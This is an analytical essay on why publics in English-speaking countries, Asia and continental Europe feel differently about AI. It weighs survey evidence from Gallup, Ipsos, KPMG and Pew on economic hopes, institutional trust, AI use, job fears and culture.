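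The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, uses random samples and interviews people by telephone or in person. Its first round, in 2019, asked people in 142 countries, including China, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 9% expected mostly harm and 59% mostly help. In North America, 47% expected mostly harm. The interviews took place three years before ChatGPT, and people who answered "mostly harm" could have had unemployment in mind as easily as catastrophe. But the results suggest that the contrast between China and North America is not just a product of online panels.

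## Why might these publics see AI differently?

Most explanations start from the contrast between English-speaking and Asian countries, but continental Europe is a useful check on all of them. People there are less nervous about AI than people in English-speaking countries and only slightly more excited, so whatever makes Australians and Canadians nervous should be weaker or less common in Germany and France.

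Gillespie and colleagues measured several of the proposed causes. This table shows expected benefits as average scores on a five-point scale. The other columns give the shares of people who think current laws and safeguards for AI are adequate, who use AI at least every few months, and who have had any AI training. The continental average covers the same nine countries as before.

| | Expected benefits (1–5) | Safeguards adequate (%) | Use AI (%) | AI training (%) |
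|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2.9 | 30 | 50 | 24 |
| Canada | 3.1 | 27 | 50 | 24 |
| Great Britain | 3.1 | 33 | 52 | 27 |
| Ireland | 3.1 | 30 | 56 | 32 |
| New Zealand | 2.9 | 23 | 50 | 24 |
| United States | 3.1 | 29 | 53 | 28 |
| Average, English-speaking Western | 3.0 | 29 | 52 | 27 |
| China | 3.7 | 69 | 89 | 64 |
| India | 4.0 | 73 | 92 | 64 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 23 | 50 | 21 |
| Singapore | 3.4 | 52 | 73 | 45 |
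| South Korea | 3.6 | 37 | 61 | 36 |
| Average, Asia | 3.6 | 51 | 73 | 46 |
| Average, continental Europe | 3.4 | 37 | 53 | 26 |

### Hopes for the economy

Ipsos ties excitement about AI to economic hopes. In 2025, the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought AI would benefit the economy. In the 2026 wave, 77% of people in China and 65% in India expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with 24% in the United States and 14% in Canada. Ipsos also contrasts countries guarding their position in the world with countries that want to change theirs.

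Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may do more good in emerging economies because it fills gaps in services. A diagnostic tool, for example, helps more where doctors are scarce. In their survey, 84% of people in emerging economies who had experience of AI reported better outcomes for people, compared with 64% in advanced economies. But the gap was just as large for enhanced creativity (80% and 59%), which has little to do with a shortage of doctors.

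South Korea and Singapore don't fit either idea well. They are rich and have good hospitals, yet most people in both are excited about AI. Hungarians are only about as excited as Germans, though Hungary is an emerging economy. Japan fits both ideas, since it is rich and its people are fairly unexcited.

Hope may help explain excitement about AI even where poverty doesn't. South Koreans expect nearly as much good from AI as people in China do, and they are excited about it. But hope and excitement are hard to tell apart in a survey. Someone who is excited about AI will probably also say that it will help the economy, so the two answers may express a single attitude.

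People in the six English-speaking countries expect less benefit from AI (scores of 2.9 to 3.1) than people in the nine continental European countries (3.2 to 3.7). The two groups are about equally rich, so wealth can't explain why the English-speaking countries are more nervous. Low expectations might, because people who see little to gain from a technology have less reason to accept its risks. India is an exception, since Indians expect more benefit than people in any other country in the table but are as nervous as Americans.

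### Trust in institutions

*'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reported that the split between countries in Ipsos's 2025 results appeared to correlate with how much people trusted their governments to regulate AI. According to Stanford HAI, which republished the figures, 31% of Americans trusted their government to do this responsibly, the lowest share in the survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%.

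Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* makes a broader version of the argument for the United States. It says that Americans distrust their institutions generally, and that AI feeds a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". This may well be part of the explanation in America, but it doesn't easily explain why Italy and Spain are much less nervous than the United States. At least half of people there told the KPMG researchers that they had little confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest.

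The KPMG team has the most detailed evidence on trust. Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a technique that fits several linked equations to the same data, and combined the answers from all 47 countries. The first equation predicts how far a person trusts AI systems:

trust = 0.62 × institutions + 0.23 × expected benefits + 0.11 × knowledge − 0.08 × perceived risks

"Institutions" combines the belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to use AI well. "Knowledge" combines training, understanding of AI and confidence in using it. If the weights are standardised, as they usually are in such models, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on institutions will score 0.62 standard deviations above average on trust, other things being equal.

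A second equation predicts whether people accept the use of AI:

acceptance = 0.43 × trust + 0.17 × institutions + 0.22 × expected benefits + 0.12 × knowledge − 0.05 × perceived risks

Confidence in institutions therefore affects acceptance both directly (0.17) and through trust (0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.27), for a total effect of 0.44. The total effect is 0.32 for expected benefits, 0.17 for knowledge and −0.08 for perceived risks. Living in an emerging economy adds no more than 0.03 once the model includes the other factors. On this account, people in India accept AI more readily than people in Canada because they have more confidence in institutions and expect more from the technology. Seeing fewer dangers explains very little of the difference.

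The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is high for a survey. This may be partly because the questions overlap. One of the four statements about safeguards is that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust AI. Also, 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy in their country that applies to AI. When these respondents rate the law as adequate, they are probably expressing a general feeling about AI or their government.

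Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data cannot show cause, because each person answered once and described only themselves. Trust in institutions could lead people to trust AI, or people who like AI could assume that somebody is overseeing it.

Answers from authoritarian states need more caution. In China, calling the law on AI inadequate means criticising the government. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. A similar correction to the 69% of Chinese respondents who find AI safeguards adequate might take it below 50%, still well above the American 29%. Fear of the state is also a poor explanation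 for India's figure, which is even higher than China's.

The bigger problem is that the model predicts trust and acceptance, but not worry. Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI and most find the safeguards adequate, but 58% are nervous. In Japan, only 23% find the safeguards adequate, yet few people told Ipsos they were nervous. Many did tell KPMG they were worried.

Between 2022 and 2024, South Korea's average score for the adequacy of AI safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7, the largest rise among the 17 countries surveyed twice. The share of Koreans who felt excited about AI rose from 57% to 75%, and no other country became more excited. But worry also rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 out of 5. If greater confidence in safeguards affected how Koreans felt about AI, it increased their excitement rather than reducing their worry.

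Ireland is a useful test of whether regulation itself reassures people. Like Germany and France, it is covered by the EU's AI Act, a comprehensive law. In 2025, people in Ireland were as nervous about AI as people in the United States, which has no such law.

### Use and familiarity

People in emerging economies report more experience with AI. In the KPMG study, 80% of them use AI at least every few months and 50% have had some training, compared with 58% and 32% in advanced economies. This familiarity may make them more enthusiastic about AI. Gillespie and colleagues find that people with AI training are almost twice as likely to trust it as people without.

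The figures for AI use probably reflect online panels better than whole countries. In Poushter and colleagues' survey for the Pew Research Center, only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of people in Japan and the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the KPMG finding that 92% of Indians use AI regularly. Stanford HAI also notes that the KPMG pattern for use at work contrasts with data on whole populations, where adoption rises with income per person. Americans may well use AI more than Indians do while liking it less.

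Even among the people surveyed, trying AI may lead people to like it, or people who already like the idea may be more likely to try it and sign up for courses. Being young and having money may also make people more likely both to use AI and to like it. More than 80% of people under 35 and of people with high incomes use AI regularly, compared with fewer than half of people over 55 and of those with low incomes.

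Between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who use AI at work rose most in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, from 34–37% to 58–66%. Worry also rose in all four, which is the opposite of what we would expect if use reduced worry. Gillespie and colleagues think that experience may have taught people about AI's limits, such as its tendency to produce false information. That could be right, but worry rose more in Finland than in any of those four countries, even though employee use there rose only from 56% to 57%.

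More recent polling also shows that AI use can rise without trust rising too. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened, while reported use kept rising. It also found that trust in AI was growing outside the English-speaking countries.

### Fear for jobs

Fear of losing one's own job does not explain the gap, because workers in several Asian countries are more likely to expect that loss. In Ipsos's 2026 wave, 64% of workers in Thailand and 58% in India thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States. A habit of giving agreeable answers may have raised the Thai and Indian figures somewhat, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than 30 points.

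Among people in the KPMG study who had experience of AI, 46% of those in emerging economies had seen or suffered job loss because of it, compared with 34% in advanced economies. Workers in emerging economies were also more likely to say that AI could do key parts of their work (53%, compared with 35% in advanced economies).

General job insecurity does not make a country nervous about AI either. In a survey by the payroll company ADP, only 5% of workers in Japan felt their jobs were secure, the lowest share of any country (Fortune, 2026). The American figure was 28%, yet Ipsos finds Americans much more nervous about AI than the Japanese.

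People's expectations for other people's jobs are a more promising explanation. In the KPMG study, 39% of employees in emerging economies thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 23% in advanced economies. Ipsos finds that Americans are among the most pessimistic in its survey about AI's effect on the job market, though they are less likely than average to expect AI to replace them in their own jobs. A Thai worker, by contrast, may expect to lose her job to AI but find a better one.

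Stanford HAI describes a similar split in 2025. It says 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% in India, Japan and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates. These figures need checking, because the chart printed with them shows answers to a different question.

### Culture and media

A popular explanation for Asian enthusiasm about AI starts with Japan. According to this account, a thinking machine doesn't seem strange there because in Shinto, objects as well as people can have spirits, whereas Christianity reserves the creation of minds for God. Japanese children also grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot, while Americans grew up with the Terminator.

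Psychologists have tested parts of this, mostly with robots. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a 14-question scale of negative attitudes to robots (*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, 2007). Culture made a difference, but the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. The samples were far from representative, since about half the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that American unease about machines goes back centuries.

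MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho similarly concluded in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009) that economic structure, government policy and other factors explain Japan's adoption of robots better than attitudes do. They compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using direct questions and a timed sorting task that picks up associations people may not report. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and both linked robots with weapons.

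A narrower cultural difference, in attitudes toward chatbots as companions, has better support. In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025), Folk, Wu and Heine surveyed 675 university students. Students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those with a European background did, and were less uncomfortable with other people befriending one. A second study of 984 adults found a similar difference between people living in China or Japan and people living in the United States. A tendency to see human qualities in technology statistically accounted for the difference. However, these findings are about companionship, and someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still worry about what AI will do to their country.

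Religion doesn't explain the pattern across countries well. People are enthusiastic about AI in Indonesia and Malaysia, which are mostly Muslim, but also in mostly Hindu India, mostly Buddhist Thailand, and mostly Catholic Mexico and Peru. Shinto can't explain the enthusiasm in all of these countries. Old beliefs alone also can't explain the jump in nervousness between late 2021 and mid-2023, although they could affect how people in different countries reacted to the same news.

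News coverage is a more likely explanation for the nervousness of the English-speaking countries. They share newspapers, television, podcasts and social media to an unusual degree, which might explain why six countries on three continents give such similar answers. Ireland has the same AI law as Germany, but it shares a language with Britain and is about as nervous as Britain. Neither Ipsos nor KPMG reports what respondents read or watch, so their surveys can't test this explanation. Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians would be a good first test, since they have the same national government but largely different media.

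### Which explanations fit excitement, and which fit nervousness?

Twenty countries have both KPMG figures and Ipsos figures in the earlier table of nervousness and excitement, which is enough for a rough test of the proposed causes. They are the six English-speaking countries, five in Asia and nine in continental Europe. The table below gives the correlation between each proposed cause and each feeling, where 1 is a perfect match, −1 a perfect opposite and 0 no relationship. With 20 countries, chance could easily produce anything between about −0.44 and 0.44.

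| KPMG measure | Correlation with excitement (Ipsos) | Correlation with nervousness (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| AI training | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Safeguards adequate | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| Expected benefits | 0.66 | −0.40 |

People tend to be more excited about AI in countries where more people use it, have training in it and are confident in its safeguards, but these measures are almost unrelated to nervousness. China and India contribute a good deal to the correlations with excitement, which are still between 0.52 and 0.75 without them. Both programmes' survey panels are skewed, which may explain some of the relationship.

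Expected benefits may be related to both feelings. The correlation between expected benefits and nervousness is −0.40, and it strengthens to −0.60 without China and India, mainly because the English-speaking countries expect the least benefit and are the most nervous. Pessimism about the job market and shared English-language news could each contribute to those low expectations, but nobody has yet measured how much.
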